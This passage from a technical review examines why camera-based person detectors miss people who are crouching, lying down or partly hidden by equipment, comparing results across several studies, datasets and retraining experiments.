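Model size may therefore matter for cameras that process images on board. On the small computer that Ono used, YOLOv5n took 0.2 seconds per image, YOLOv5s took 0.4 and YOLOv5x took 2.7. A camera maker that chose the fastest model for a cheap device might be choosing the one most affected by posture. This is only a plausible risk, though, because the 300 images show just one person.

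The scoring was also lenient. Ono counted any box with an overlap score of at least 0.2 as a detection and kept boxes with confidence as low as 0.01. If unusual postures lower a detector's confidence but it still produces a box, this test would mostly hide the problem. An installed camera with a confidence threshold of 0.25 or higher might discard those boxes.

In the paper's 160 images described as simulated search and rescue, the best of these detectors reached an average precision of only 53.8, but the "people" were clothes laid on the ground with nobody in them. Ono acknowledges that such targets lack a human shape and that the low scores were not a failure of the detectors, which often labelled the clothes as something else, such as a dog or a kite. Finding clothes can help a search, but these scores don't measure how often the detectors miss people.

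### Standing still and walking

Walking people scored 23 to 45 points higher than standing people, depending on the detector, in the recordings by Kramer and colleagues. This is surprising if standing people are supposed to be easy to detect. Driving data show a smaller difference in the same direction.

In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians photographed from cars in 31 European cities. The images come with each pedestrian's joint positions, so the team could sort people by the angles of their legs. One group had straight legs close together, as most people do when standing still. The other had at least one knee bent by more than 12 degrees, or legs spread apart, as in walking.

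At a confidence threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight legs than for other people. For YOLOv12-X, a large general-purpose model, the difference was 12.1 points. The sizes of the two groups imply that it missed about 26% of people with straight legs and 14% of the others. Among people more than 110 pixels tall, those with straight legs still had a higher miss rate, so distance is unlikely to explain the difference. People seen from the side had higher miss rates than people seen from the front or back.

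Pezzementi and colleagues also reported better results for moving people. The RPN+BF detector, for instance, had an average detection rate of 57.9% for moving people and 40.5% for static ones. They noted that the moving people were less often hidden and spent less time far from the camera. The detectors worked on single images, so movement itself could not have helped them.

The driving data do not show that crouching makes people easier to find by bending their knees. The group with bent or spread legs contains nearly 120,000 pedestrians, most of whom were probably just walking, so any crouching pedestrians would have almost no effect on its average. Pedestrians can also be put in the wrong group when a knee bends towards the camera, as it does in someone crouching face-on, because that angle is hard to measure in a flat image.

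The size of the posture gap also depends on whether lying people are compared with walking or standing people. In the rescue recordings, BEVFusion's score for lying people is 40 points below its score for walking people, but only 10 points below its score for standing people. CenterPoint's score for lying people is 39 points below its score for walking people and 2 points above its score for standing people. A report that groups standing and walking people as "upright" could therefore show a large or small gap, depending on how many of them were walking.

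### Why the figures do not share a scale

The table lists one result from each study. It includes the leg comparison because that is the largest test on real images, even though it doesn't isolate any non-upright posture.

| Study and detector | Images | Score | Groups compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pezzementi and colleagues, RPN+BF | Real orchards, with mannequins for falls | Average detection rate | Typical; falling, lying or on a ladder | 48.8%; 14.0% |
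| Agarwal and colleagues, YOLO11s | Rendered construction sites | Recall | Standing; kneeling, squatting or bent over | 54.6%; about 37% |
| Kramer and colleagues, BEVFusion | Real rescue-style recordings | Average precision for 3D boxes | Walking; lying | 62.6; 22.3 |
| Ono, YOLOv5x | Real scenes | Average precision with a loose overlap limit | Ordinary scenes; one person in extreme postures | 97.8; 97.6 |
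| Khoshkdahan and colleagues, YOLOv12-X | Real city streets | Miss rate | Straight legs; bent or spread legs | About 26%; about 14% |

Subtracting these results from 100 gives a plain miss rate only for the recall figures from Gritt. For the average detection rate, it gives a miss rate averaged over 45 combinations of false-alarm rate and overlap limit. Average precision can't be converted to a miss rate because it also depends on the false boxes a detector draws.

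False boxes make average precision hard to report by posture, because a box with no person in it has no posture. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 walking people and 100 lying people, and a detector finds 80% of each group while also drawing 200 false boxes. If all 200 count against both groups, precision (the share of boxes that are correct) is 800 / 1,000 = 80% for walking people and 80 / 280 = 29% for lying people. Average precision would then be much lower for lying people, even though the miss rate is 20% for both groups. Agarwal and colleagues note that precision by posture requires a rule for assigning false boxes to postures, and different rules would give different results.

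A detector's miss rate on the same images can vary widely with its confidence threshold. YOLOv12-X missed 5.5% of the European pedestrians when every box counted, and 51.3% when only boxes with a confidence of at least 0.75 counted. The gap between the two leg groups grew from 4.6 to 15.7 percentage points over the same range, which is a good reason to measure the gap between postures at the threshold a camera will use.

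These figures give reason to expect some drop in detection when people are low to the ground. The results vary so much between detectors that a fixed penalty for posture seems unlikely, and none of the figures can replace the invented 30% miss rate in a calculation for a particular camera.

### Measurements that are still missing

As of October 2026, no published test of a current camera detector on real images appears to give separate recall figures for crouching, kneeling, sitting and lying people. The rescue recordings come closest, but they have no crouching group, and their results are average precision for three-dimensional boxes, not recall.

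There is less evidence for construction sites. The Gritt experiment tested posture only in rendered scenes, and its team lists tests on real images as a next step. Site managers therefore have no published figure for how often a detector misses a real worker who is kneeling or has collapsed.

The European driving images might help measure the miss rate for crouching people, because their joint positions would allow someone to pick out pedestrians with sharply bent knees. They are less promising for people lying on the road, because the pose labels cover only people whose boxes are more than 60 pixels tall. A person lying across the view in a box 170 pixels wide and 50 high would have no pose label, while the same person standing at the same distance would easily qualify.

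## People partly hidden by equipment

A worker who kneels to free a jammed conveyor is often partly hidden behind it. In workplaces, low postures and occlusion, where something hides part of a person from the camera, tend to occur together, but most studies measure only one of them. Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022) distinguish several causes of occlusion in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*. An object or another person can be in the way, the edge of the image can cut someone off, or one part of the body can cover another. Annotators have typically overlooked this last kind, called self-occlusion, although it happens whenever someone folds their legs beneath them.

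### Where "partial" begins

Researchers sort people by how much of the body is hidden, but their cutoffs differ. The table compares three benchmarks: Caltech, the Los Angeles benchmark of Dollár and colleagues; NREC's orchard benchmark; and EuroCity Persons, the source of the street images that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Least hidden | Middle group | Most hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
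| Caltech | None: 0% hidden | Partial: 1–35% | Heavy: 35–80% |
| EuroCity Persons | Low: 10–40% | Moderate: 40–80% | Strong: over 80% |
| NREC | Clear: under 30% | Partial: 30–70% | Heavy: over 70% |

In Caltech, "partial" occlusion means that 65–100% of the person is visible. In NREC it means 30–70%, so the two ranges overlap only at 65–70%. A worker half hidden by a machine is heavily occluded by Caltech's definition and partly occluded by NREC's, so a good score on Caltech's partial group is little evidence that a detector will find such workers.

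The methods of measuring the share differ too. Zhang, Benenson and Schiele (2017), in *CityPersons*, another collection of street images, asked annotators to draw a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet. Software then made a full-body box 0.41 times as wide as it is tall, and compared it with the tightest box around the visible part:

visible share = area of visible box / area of full-body box

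This method works for people who are walking. A worker standing sideways in full view might fill a box only 30 pixels wide and 100 high. The method assumes a full width of 41 pixels at that height, so the worker would count as 73% visible (30 / 41) with nothing in front of them. A kneeling worker in a box 60 wide and 100 high would count as 146% visible. Zhang and colleagues avoided such results by giving people who were sitting or in unusual postures only a visible box, so the dataset has no occlusion share for the people most relevant to this report.

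Gilroy and colleagues instead measured body surface, adapting the "Rule of Nines" that emergency medics use to estimate the extent of burns. The head counts for 9% of the body, each half of the torso for 18%, each arm for 9% and each leg for 18%. Software locates body points such as knees and elbows, checks which are visible, and adds up the parts. If a load hides a standing person from the feet to just below the hips, this method counts 36% of the body as hidden, although nearly half of the person's box is out of sight.

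On 200 images of people in poses such as walking and cycling, this estimate followed the true share of hidden pixels more closely than the CityPersons rule. It also counts body parts hidden by the person's own body, which complicates its use for low postures. For example, it would rate someone kneeling on an open floor with both ankles tucked out of sight as 18% occluded.

### Labelling the whole body or the visible part

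A dataset's designers also have to decide whether the ground-truth box around a partly hidden person covers the whole body or only the visible part. In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset*, Braun, Krebs and colleagues (2018) had annotators estimate the person's full extent, which the researchers considered useful for later steps such as tracking. Pezzementi and colleagues chose the visible part for the NREC dataset. They argued that a full-body box requires annotators to assume a pose they can't see, and that a stereo camera can only measure the distance to what is visible.

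Neither labelling rule is more lenient in itself, but a detector trained under one and tested under the other can be marked as missing people it found. Suppose that 40% of a worker's full-body box is visible above a pallet. A box around exactly the visible part has an overlap score of 0.4 with the full-body box, whichever one is the label and whichever is the detector's output. At a limit of 0.5, the detection counts as a miss in both cases.

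Low postures make it harder for annotators to guess the full height of a partly hidden person. If a crouching person's full box is 100 pixels high and only the top 45 rows are visible, the visible share is 45%. An annotator who thought the person was standing might draw a box 180 pixels high, which would lower the visible share to 25%. Under NREC's definitions, that mistake would move the person from partial to heavy occlusion and so exclude them from the benchmark's main score. Annotators who box only the visible part don't have to guess the box's size, but they still have to guess the occlusion level. The mistake is probably rarer in NREC's staged recordings, where the video shows people before and after they are hidden, than in footage of strangers.

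### Detection rates as more of a person disappears

People who are partly hidden in street images are often also far away or badly lit. To isolate the effect of occlusion, Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues assembled 724 images containing 820 people, from fully visible to 99% hidden, for *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (2022). Some people stood behind real obstacles, and in other images the researchers superimposed an obstacle.

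In tests of seven detectors trained on everyday photographs, the number of people found generally began to fall markedly once more than half of the body was hidden. RetinaNet declined earlier, at about 30%. SSD and SSDlite, two fast detectors, still found a very high share of people who were up to 60% hidden, but they produced roughly 100 times as many false boxes as Faster R-CNN, a slower design. In one example image, SSD's only correct box had a confidence of about 0.2, compared with 0.88 for Faster R-CNN. A camera with a confidence threshold of 0.25 would have discarded SSD's box.

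The orchard benchmark shows the same decline outdoors. The table gives average detection rates, as in the earlier comparison of poses.

| Detector | Clear | Partial occlusion | Heavy occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiscale Foveal Context | 67.3% | 47.2% | 16.8% |
| MS-CNN | 60.7% | 40.9% | 7.3% |
| RPN+BF | 52.1% | 31.8% | 9.9% |
| DetectNet | 10.5% | 6.1% | 0.3% |

The three better detectors each lost about 20 points between clear views and partial occlusion. The heavy-occlusion figures are less certain because the paper's text gives different ones, 26% for the team's own detector, Multiscale Foveal Context, and 13% for RPN+BF. Both sets of figures rank those two detectors in the same order.

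Some of the loss probably comes from size, because NREC's boxes enclose only the visible part of a person and so shrink when the rest is hidden. A box of 40 by 80 pixels has an area of 3,200 pixels, which the benchmark classes as medium. If the person's lower 60% is hidden, the area falls to 1,280 pixels, which counts as small. Multiscale Foveal Context scored 70.7% on medium boxes and 47.6% on small ones.

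In the orchards, people were usually heavily occluded for only a few frames, as they stepped into or out of view, and often only an arm or a leg was showing. Even Pezzementi and colleagues found many of these people very difficult to identify without the surrounding frames. A tractor's camera may get a better view a moment later, but a worker who has collapsed behind a machine can stay heavily occluded for as long as the camera is recording.

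Detectors also perform much worse on partly hidden people in street scenes. Feifel and colleagues collected published scores for detectors on CityPersons. Log-average miss rates were 6–7% for people at least 90% visible and 33–53% for those less than 65% visible. They also sorted the occluded pedestrians by cause and found that other people hid 438 of them, objects hid 364 and a mixture of both hid 130. Crowds are less of a problem behind a row of machines, so a heavy-occlusion score from a city centre partly measures how well detectors handle people hidden by other people, rather than by equipment.

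### Which hidden joints go with more misses

Khoshkdahan and colleagues used their 194,909 European pedestrians to ask whether it matters which part of the body is out of sight. The images come with 17 labelled points on each person, from ankles to eyes, each marked visible or hidden. For each point and each of eight detectors, they calculated:

difference = miss rate when the joint is hidden − miss rate when it is visible

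This is the "Equal Opportunity Difference", a measure from fairness research. The table shows the average over all eight detectors at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| Body region | Average rise in miss rate | Individual joints, rounded |
|---|---|---|
| Lower body | 21.1 points | Ankles 23, knees 23, hips 18 |
| Upper body | 12.2 points | Elbows 13, shoulders 13, wrists 11 |
| Head | 4.7 points | Ears 6, eyes 4, nose 4 |

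YOLOv12-X missed 18.9% of people overall, and its miss rate was 32.9 percentage points higher when the left ankle was hidden than when it was visible. If about 40% of people had that ankle hidden, which is close to the average for all joints, the detector missed roughly 6% of people whose ankle was visible and 39% of those whose ankle was hidden.

A hidden ankle may not cause that rise on its own, because whatever hides an ankle often hides the knee too, and the comparison looks at each joint separately without adjusting for how much else is hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues describe the typical case as someone behind a low, wide obstacle such as a car, with only the upper body showing. In a warehouse, a loaded pallet hides the lower body in much the same way.

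The small effect for the head is even harder to interpret. These labels include self-occlusion, so a person facing away counts as having hidden eyes and a hidden nose, though their body may be in full view. The result doesn't show that a detector copes well when an object covers someone's head. Gilroy and colleagues compared 568 people whose heads were visible with 252 whose heads were not. In both groups, detection worsened as the total share of the person hidden increased, and they found no sign that the detectors depended on seeing a head.

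When the left ankle was hidden, Cascade R-CNN's miss rate rose by only 6.4 points, while those of MGAN and the two general-purpose YOLOv12 models rose by about 32 or 33. Labelling rules may explain part of the difference. The images were labelled with full-body boxes, whereas the general-purpose models had learned from COCO, where boxes enclose only what is visible. Such a model could box a person's upper body correctly and still be counted as missing that person. But MGAN was also trained on full-body boxes, from CityPersons, so the mismatch can't be the whole explanation.

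Most of these pedestrians were upright, so the 21-point rise for lower-body joints is not an estimate for a kneeling worker whose legs are hidden.

### A worker kneeling behind a pallet

Much of the work done close to the ground is beside or underneath something. Agarwal and colleagues describe solar-construction crews who kneel behind piles of material and work beneath the panels, partly hidden by structural supports. The same obstacle hides a larger share of a crouching person than of a standing one, because less of the crouching person's body rises above it.

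Suppose a load 0.8 metres high stands half a metre in front of a worker. Treating the load as a thin wall, the height it hides is:

hidden height = load height − (camera height − load height) × gap / (distance to worker − gap)

The load hides the lowest 0.68 metres from a wall camera 3 metres up and 10 metres from the worker. It hides the lowest 0.84 metres from a robot's camera 0.4 metres up and 5 metres away, because that camera's line of sight slopes upwards over the load.

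| Worker's posture | Height of the body | Hidden from the wall camera | Hidden from the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 1.7 m | 40% | 50% |
| Kneeling and bent forward | 1.0 m | 68% | 84% |
| Lying across the view | 0.3 m | 100% | 100% |

Both cameras see at least half of the standing worker. The robot sees only the top 16 centimetres of the kneeling worker, who would fall into NREC's heavy group. As the robot drives closer, the load hides more of the kneeling worker, reaching 93% at 2 metres, even though the visible part becomes larger in the image. A robot programmed to assume that people become easier to detect as it approaches could be wrong in this situation.

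Neither camera sees the worker who is lying down. No person detector can find someone who is completely out of view, however well it detects fallen people. Another camera on the other side of the equipment might help, or the robot could treat unseen space as occupied.

### Separating posture from occlusion

The shape of the box around the visible part of a person isn't enough to tell whether the person is crouching or partly hidden. In the example from Agarwal and colleagues, the width-to-height ratio is 0.37 for the standing worker and 0.60 for the kneeling one. If a pallet hides the lower 38% of the standing worker, the ratio for the visible part rises to 0.37 / 0.62, or 0.60, the same as for the kneeling worker. If a machine hides the left or right half of the kneeling worker, the ratio falls to 0.30, which is close to that of someone standing.

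A test has to record each person's posture independently, for instance from the instructions given to the person being filmed or from a second camera with a clear view. Software that estimates joint positions is not a safe substitute, because it has the least information when much of the body is hidden. The test also has to record how much of the body is hidden and what hides it, with self-occlusion noted separately. Otherwise a person kneeling on an open floor and a person standing behind a low box could end up in the same group.

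Testing a detector on standing and kneeling workers, both in clear view and partly hidden, would show whether kneeling reduces detection more when a worker is partly hidden. Suppose, as an invented example, that a detector finds 95% of standing workers and 85% of kneeling workers in clear view, and 75% of standing workers behind a load. If the two losses added up, it would find 65% of kneeling workers behind a load. If it finds only 40%, the combination lowers detection by another 25 percentage points, which separate tests of posture and occlusion would not show.

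For the hidden half of that comparison, researchers can either place the same load in front of both postures or hide the same share of each worker. Using the same load measures the risk in an actual aisle, but the kneeling worker will be more hidden, as could happen in the rendered construction scenes. Matching the hidden share isolates posture. In the wall-camera example, that means hiding about 1.16 metres of the standing worker rather than 0.68. Agarwal and colleagues recommend reporting recall for each posture, broken down by the share hidden and the height of the box, with the number of people in each group.

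Streets and orchards are imperfect substitutes for factories and hospitals. Leaves hide scattered patches of a person, while a machine guard hides everything below a straight edge. A hospital bed might completely hide a patient on the floor from one side but leave them in full view from the other.

The NREC recordings could still provide a first answer for crouching. People stood and crouched at the same positions in the rows, including among the branches, at the edge of the trees, and in the centre, where weeds hid them from below. The published results give posture and occlusion separately, but the dataset is public, records the pose for each video, and lets users combine its filters. A researcher could use the existing labels to compare standing and crouching people at each level of occlusion.

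## Why detectors miss these people, and whether retraining helps

A detector may miss a kneeling or lying person because of its training images, its design, or the settings of the installed camera. Several of these causes usually apply at once, so the best evidence about any one of them comes from experiments in which researchers tried to remove it.

### Too few examples

A network learns what a person looks like from labelled examples, and few of those show anyone close to the ground. Ono cites an estimate that about 85% of the people in COCO, a dataset used to train many general-purpose detectors, are upright. Although Pezzementi and colleagues staged falls, unusual poses made up only about 1/17 of their orange-grove data and 1/6 of their apple-orchard data.

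Construction images show the same shortage. Agarwal and colleagues at Gritt Robotics built a library of 3,762 workers from site images, and 84 of them (2.23%) were in low poses. The share was 0.95% in Gritt's own footage and 10.52% in construction images from outside the company. The two sources differ in camera placement, the work people were doing and how the images were chosen, so neither figure shows how often workers kneel. But a detector trained only on Gritt's own footage would have had only about 31 examples of low poses.

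Training on more examples of unusual poses seems to help. When Pezzementi and colleagues trained their own detector only on data from the orange orchard, its average detection rate for unusual poses was 13.0%. Training only on apple orchard data gave 37.6%, and training on both gave 41.1%. The apple training set is smaller but contains roughly twice as many unusual poses, about 2,600 against 1,300 if the overall shares hold in each part of the data. But on the same assumption, about two-thirds of the unusual poses in the test also came from the apple orchard, which gave the detector trained on apple data an advantage unrelated to posture.

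Kramer and colleagues' rescue recordings give clearer evidence, because scores for lying people fell to near zero when the training data included no lying people. Extra images of ordinary pedestrians do not make up for missing poses. When Pezzementi's team added the Los Angeles street images to the training data from both orchards, the detection rate for unusual poses fell from 41.1% to 38.1%, and the rate for typical poses also fell slightly.

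### Examples lost to a quality filter

Some examples of low poses exist in the raw footage but never reach the training set. Labelling body joints by hand across months of video is expensive, so Gritt's team used software. A detector first proposed about 7,000 people, and a second program estimated the position of each person's joints and how uncertain each estimate was. A filter kept people with a detection confidence of at least 0.5 and an average joint uncertainty of at most 150 millimetres. A folded or half-hidden body is harder to reconstruct, so the filter can discard it for high joint uncertainty even when the box around it is accurate.

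Agarwal and colleagues tested whether the filter rejected low poses more often than others. They first sorted the rejected people by their estimated joint positions, and low poses appeared to pass at 0.32 times the rate of other poses. But the filter had rejected these people because those same estimates were unreliable. When the team added similar errors to trustworthy poses, a similar share of them looked like low poses. The team therefore discarded the result and tried four other ways of recognising a low pose.

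| Check | What marks a low pose | Pass rate relative to other people | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box shape | A box that is wide for its height | 0.26 | A partly hidden standing person can have the same shape |
| Vertical body span | A skeleton that covers little height for its size | 0.43–0.47 | It still depends on the estimated joints |
| Scene-based alignment | The joints, after software works out from the surroundings which way is up | 0.66 | Joint errors can still put someone in the wrong group |
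| Image appearance | The look of the cropped picture, judged by a separate classifier | 0.50 | Nobody has checked its accuracy on the rejected people |

A ratio of 0.50 means that if 80% of other people pass the filter, only 40% of people in low poses do. The third check exists because the original method assumed that the direction from ankles to pelvis is upwards. That assumption works for someone standing but can fail badly for someone kneeling or bent double. In some frames with low poses, the two estimates of "up" pointed in nearly opposite directions.

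All four checks indicate that the filter is stricter with low poses, and their agreement is some evidence of this because they have different weaknesses. But all four are less reliable on people who are hard to see, and the filter rejects many such people. Settling the matter would require a person to look through a sample of accepted and rejected images, which Gritt's team lists as a next step.

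The ratios allow a rough estimate of how common low poses were before filtering. If *s* is their share afterwards and *r* is the ratio:

share before filtering = (*s* / *r*) / (*s* / *r* + 1 − *s*)

With *s* at 2.23%, the original share of workers in low poses is 3.3% for the highest ratio and 8.1% for the lowest. These are only rough estimates, because the checks define low poses differently and the team also removed near-identical poses from neighbouring frames. They do suggest that low poses were already scarce and that the filter made them scarcer.

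The joint-uncertainty limit caused most of the imbalance, and changing the confidence limit had much less effect. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend keeping every valid box for training person detectors, even when the joint estimate fails. They have not yet trained a detector this way to see whether it finds more people.

Their remedy also can't recover anyone the first detector missed. If that detector overlooks kneeling workers, they never reach the filter, and a new detector trained on the results may miss them too. Fixing this requires people to draw boxes on at least some of the raw images.

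### Boxes that do not fit

A lying person fits badly into the upright template boxes of older detectors, such as the single shape 0.41 times as wide as it is tall. Suppose someone is lying across the view in a box 160 pixels wide and 50 high, an area of 8,000 pixels. An upright template with the same area is about 57.3 pixels wide and 139.7 high. If both boxes have the same centre, they share an area 57.3 pixels wide and 50 high, or about 2,864 pixels:

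overlap score = 2,864 / (8,000 + 8,000 − 2,864) = 0.22

Equal area gives the highest score, so making the template larger or smaller lowers it. By the same calculation, the problem is much worse for people lying down than for people kneeling.

| Person's box | Width divided by height | Best overlap with a 0.41 template |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling worker in Gritt's example | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Crouching person, 80 by 100 pixels | 0.80 | 0.56 |
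| Person in a square box | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| Person lying across the view, 160 by 50 pixels | 3.20 | 0.22 |

A low overlap does harm during training, when the software labels each template position as "person" or "background". For their orchard detector, Pezzementi and colleagues labeled templates with an overlap above 0.7 as person and those below 0.3 as background, and ignored the rest. If all the templates were upright, that rule would label every template over the lying person as background, which would train the network not to respond to that person.

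*Expecting the Unexpected* (Huang and Ramanan, 2017) instead sets the background limit at 0.2, so the software would ignore a lying person with a fit of 0.22 and the network would learn nothing from them. The original Faster R-CNN partly avoids this problem by always counting the best-fitting template as a person, however poor the fit.

Both teams used a wider range of shapes for their own detectors. Pezzementi and colleagues grouped the boxes in their training data into 25 templates, five of which they added for unusual poses. They gave the same 25 to RPN+BF, which still did far worse on unusual poses than their own detector. Suitable templates therefore weren't enough, though a detector that uses templates may still need them.

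Ono cites YOLOv8 as a design without templates, and its successors YOLO11 and YOLO26 also have none. DETR and RT-DETR, which use transformer networks, don't depend on upright templates either. YOLO11s still found fewer workers in low poses than standing workers in Gritt's rendered scenes, so the posture gap persists even without templates. Template shape may matter in older cameras and robots still in use.

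### Small figures and missing surroundings

Someone who kneels also becomes shorter in the image, but in Gritt's rendered scenes, height seemed to account for less than half of the gap. The audit of the quality filter supports this, because the filter still rejected wide boxes more often after the team accounted for box height. A sharper camera should therefore help with small figures without removing the effect of posture.

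A small, low figure can also look like a sack or a tarpaulin if the detector uses only the pixels inside the bounding box. Pezzementi and colleagues gave their detector a 300-by-300-pixel window around every candidate, with the outer parts at lower resolution. For the smallest people, about 99% of that window showed the surroundings, which could include clues such as a shadow on the ground.

On medium-sized people, their detector scored 70.7% and RPN+BF scored 67.7%. On small people, the scores were 47.6% and 15.7%. The extra context probably explains much of that difference, but it's less clear whether it also explains the advantage on unusual poses. The team credits that advantage to its separate templates for different box shapes, but it didn't test the detector with only the templates or only the extra context.

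A detector that uses a person's surroundings can learn patterns that hold for only one camera. In the orchard recordings, small people were usually near the top of the image, so a wide window around them extends past the edge. Pezzementi and colleagues note that the network could learn to associate small people with that part of the image. That association would be wrong for a camera mounted at a different angle.

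### Thresholds tuned on upright people

Even if the network proposes a box around a lying person, the confidence threshold can remove it. Agarwal and colleagues chose their threshold of 0.45 by a common method, which is to take the value with the highest F1 score on a set of validation images. F1 balances finding people against avoiding false boxes:

F1 = 2 × people found / (people present + boxes reported)

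When nearly everyone in the validation images is upright, missing the others barely lowers F1. Suppose the images contain 990 upright people and 10 non-upright ones. At a threshold of 0.45, the detector finds 900 upright people and 2 non-upright ones, with 60 false boxes. Its F1 is 2 × 902 / (1,000 + 962), or 0.92. At 0.25, it finds 920 upright people and 7 non-upright ones, with 130 false boxes, and its F1 is 2 × 927 / (1,000 + 1,057), or 0.90. Choosing the threshold with the higher F1 means using 0.45, where the detector misses 8 of the 10 non-upright people.

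Gritt's validation set had only 128 people in 50 images. If people in low poses were as rare there as in the company's library, the set contained about three of them, far too few to influence the choice.

An installer could instead tune the threshold on images with plenty of people on the ground and accept more false alarms, but this works only up to a point. An and colleagues tested detectors on fallen people and found that precision dropped sharply as recall approached 0.83. In the orchards, lowering DetectNet's threshold eventually stopped reducing misses and only added false alarms. Adjusting the threshold can't help detect a person if the network produces no usable box for them.

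### Adding unusual and fallen people to the training data

The most direct remedy is to train detectors on more images of such people. Huang and Ramanan tried this in 2017 with pedestrians in dangerous situations. They collected 951 images, some by searching Google and Baidu for phrases such as "pedestrian fall" and "dangerous bike rider", and the rest from an existing collection. They used half for training and half for testing.

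Because they had fewer than 500 training images, the researchers used a game engine to render more scenes, each with four to eight human figures from a library of 20, in random positions and rotations. Many of the renders looked implausible, so the researchers trained a second network to tell renders from photographs and kept the renders it most often misclassified as photographs. The table shows miss rates on the real test images at one false alarm per ten images.

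| Training data | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Rendered images only | 83.5% |
| Real dangerous scenes only | 72.4% |
| Rendered images, then real ones | 48.5% |
| Rendered images, then real ones mixed with selected renders, then real ones again | 42.5% |

Most of the improvement came from combining rendered and real images, and the selection step added another six percentage points. The same network trained only on the Los Angeles street images missed 58.8%, and RPN+BF, also trained on those images, missed 54.5%. Four older detectors missed between 72% and 96%, according to the Huang and Ramanan conference poster.

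The experiment shows that a modest number of well-chosen images can make a large difference. It is unclear how much of that difference applies to people on the ground, because the test set includes many cyclists and motorcyclists, as well as people crossing the road while looking at their phones, and Huang and Ramanan did not break the results down by posture.

VFP290K has far more people on the ground. An and colleagues recruited 15 volunteers to walk, wander and fall in streets, parks and buildings, and extracted 294,713 frames from 178 videos at 49 locations. They labelled someone as fallen only if both shoulders were on the ground, or one shoulder for a sideways fall. If something hid the upper body, everything from the hips to the feet had to be on the ground. A crouching or kneeling person in clear view would not qualify.

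After training on this dataset, seven detectors had average precision between 81.3 and 91.0 at an overlap threshold of 0.5. These scores are good, but they combine results for fallen and non-fallen people, and the detectors had to classify each person as well as find them. An and colleagues didn't test the same detectors without the new training data, so we can't tell from these scores how much it helped. The dataset also leaves out bad weather, very small figures and some age groups.

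A small indoor study reports almost no difference in recall between people in normal and abnormal poses after retraining. In *Real-Time Video Anomaly Detection Using YOLO Pose Estimation and CLIP-Based Semantic Scoring*, Warnasooriya, Hajian and colleagues (2026) took a compact YOLO11 model pretrained on COCO and trained it further on security footage from Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok. They labelled 1,154 frames by hand and added altered copies to bring the total to 2,864. In 237 test images containing 360 people, the model found 98% of people in normal poses and 96% of those in abnormal ones.

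Precision was lower for abnormal poses, at 86% against 95%, so the high recall came with more false boxes. "Abnormal" covered falling, lying and sitting on the floor, but also fighting, which people may do standing up. The paper doesn't report the number of people in each group. If 120 of the 360 were in abnormal poses, 96% recall would mean about five misses, and chance alone would give a range of roughly 91% to 98%. The true uncertainty is larger because the images came from only seven videos, where one person can appear in many similar frames.

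There is also no result for the same model before the extra training, so the 96% doesn't measure how much retraining helped. It does show that a small detector can find nearly everyone on the floor in familiar surroundings, but Warnasooriya and colleagues warn that training on these indoor scenes may make the model less reliable in very different places.

### Looking for clothing instead of a body shape

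Changing the sensor reduces the dependence on training images. The camera that Ono built at Fujifilm detects clothing, which reflects light much the same way whether the wearer is standing or lying down. It records four narrow bands of light, from blue to deep red at the edge of the infrared. A very small network classifies every pixel separately as clothing or background, and the software draws a box around each patch of clothing. Ono trained the network on measurements of 84 types of clothing and 35 background materials.

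The camera's average precision was 95.7 on the images of one person in extreme postures, close to the 97.6 of the largest YOLOv5 model. It scored 93.5 on the simulated rescue images, where the best conventional detector scored 53.8. On a small computer, it processed 23 images a second, compared with fewer than five for the smallest YOLOv5 model.

The rescue result overstates how well the method works, because the boxes used as correct answers enclosed only the empty clothes, which are what the camera is meant to detect. Ono also chose this version of the network from 42 training runs, partly because it gave few false alarms. Detecting empty clothes would cause frequent false alarms in a laundry or a clothes shop.

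In ordinary scenes, the camera scored only 34.0, against 97.8 for the largest YOLOv5 model. It drew one box around people standing close together, often boxed only a shirt or a pair of trousers, and failed when clothing reflected light much as the background did. It needs daylight and a calibration shot of a white plate before each scene, and mud or water on clothing can change the reflected light. Ono presents it as a complement to ordinary detectors. It might suit a drone searching in daylight, but there's no evidence yet that it would work for a security camera in a corridor at night.

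Heat is another signal that doesn't depend on posture, but adding a thermal camera doesn't automatically solve the problem. Ono points out that most software for thermal images still looks for a human outline. This may partly explain why, in the rescue recordings, the detectors with thermal cameras did no better on people lying down than some that used only a laser scanner.

### Whether the gains carry over to new places

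A detector that performs well in one building may have learned features of that building as well as features of people. An and colleagues tested this by training detectors on one type of place and scoring them on another. The table shows average precision for two of their four detectors, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

| Tested on | Detector | Trained on streets | Trained on parks | Trained on buildings |
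|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streets | RetinaNet | 77.0 | 74.3 | 65.4 |
| Streets | YOLOv5 | 66.9 | 67.1 | 22.6 |
| Parks | RetinaNet | 66.4 | 73.7 | 58.7 |
| Parks | YOLOv5 | 39.8 | 69.2 | 20.9 |
| Buildings | RetinaNet | 82.8 | 85.1 | 80.4 |
| Buildings | YOLOv5 | 67.5 | 80.2 | 60.6 |

The detectors trained on park footage did well almost everywhere, and even beat those trained on building footage when tested in buildings. This is probably because the park footage is more varied, covering 30 locations while the building footage covers only six. The park footage also has almost nine times as many frames, which may also have helped. Results depended on the detector too. After training on building footage, RetinaNet still had a usable score on streets, while YOLOv5's score fell to 22.6.

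Camera height had a large effect. YOLOv5 scored 71.8 on footage from cameras mounted above 3 metres when it was trained on such footage, but 35.0 when it was trained only on footage from lower cameras. Retraining helped less with darkness, as training on night footage instead of day footage raised YOLOv5's night score only from 39.2 to 41.4, although there was less night footage to train on. All these scores include people who had not fallen, so they measure how well the training transfers in general, and the loss for people on the ground may be larger or smaller.

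When Pezzementi and colleagues trained their detector only on images from the apple orchard, it scored 61.1% there and 41.9% in the orange grove. Training on images from both raised the scores to 65.8% and 59.1%. Each orchard's images improved results in the other, while street images had not helped in either.

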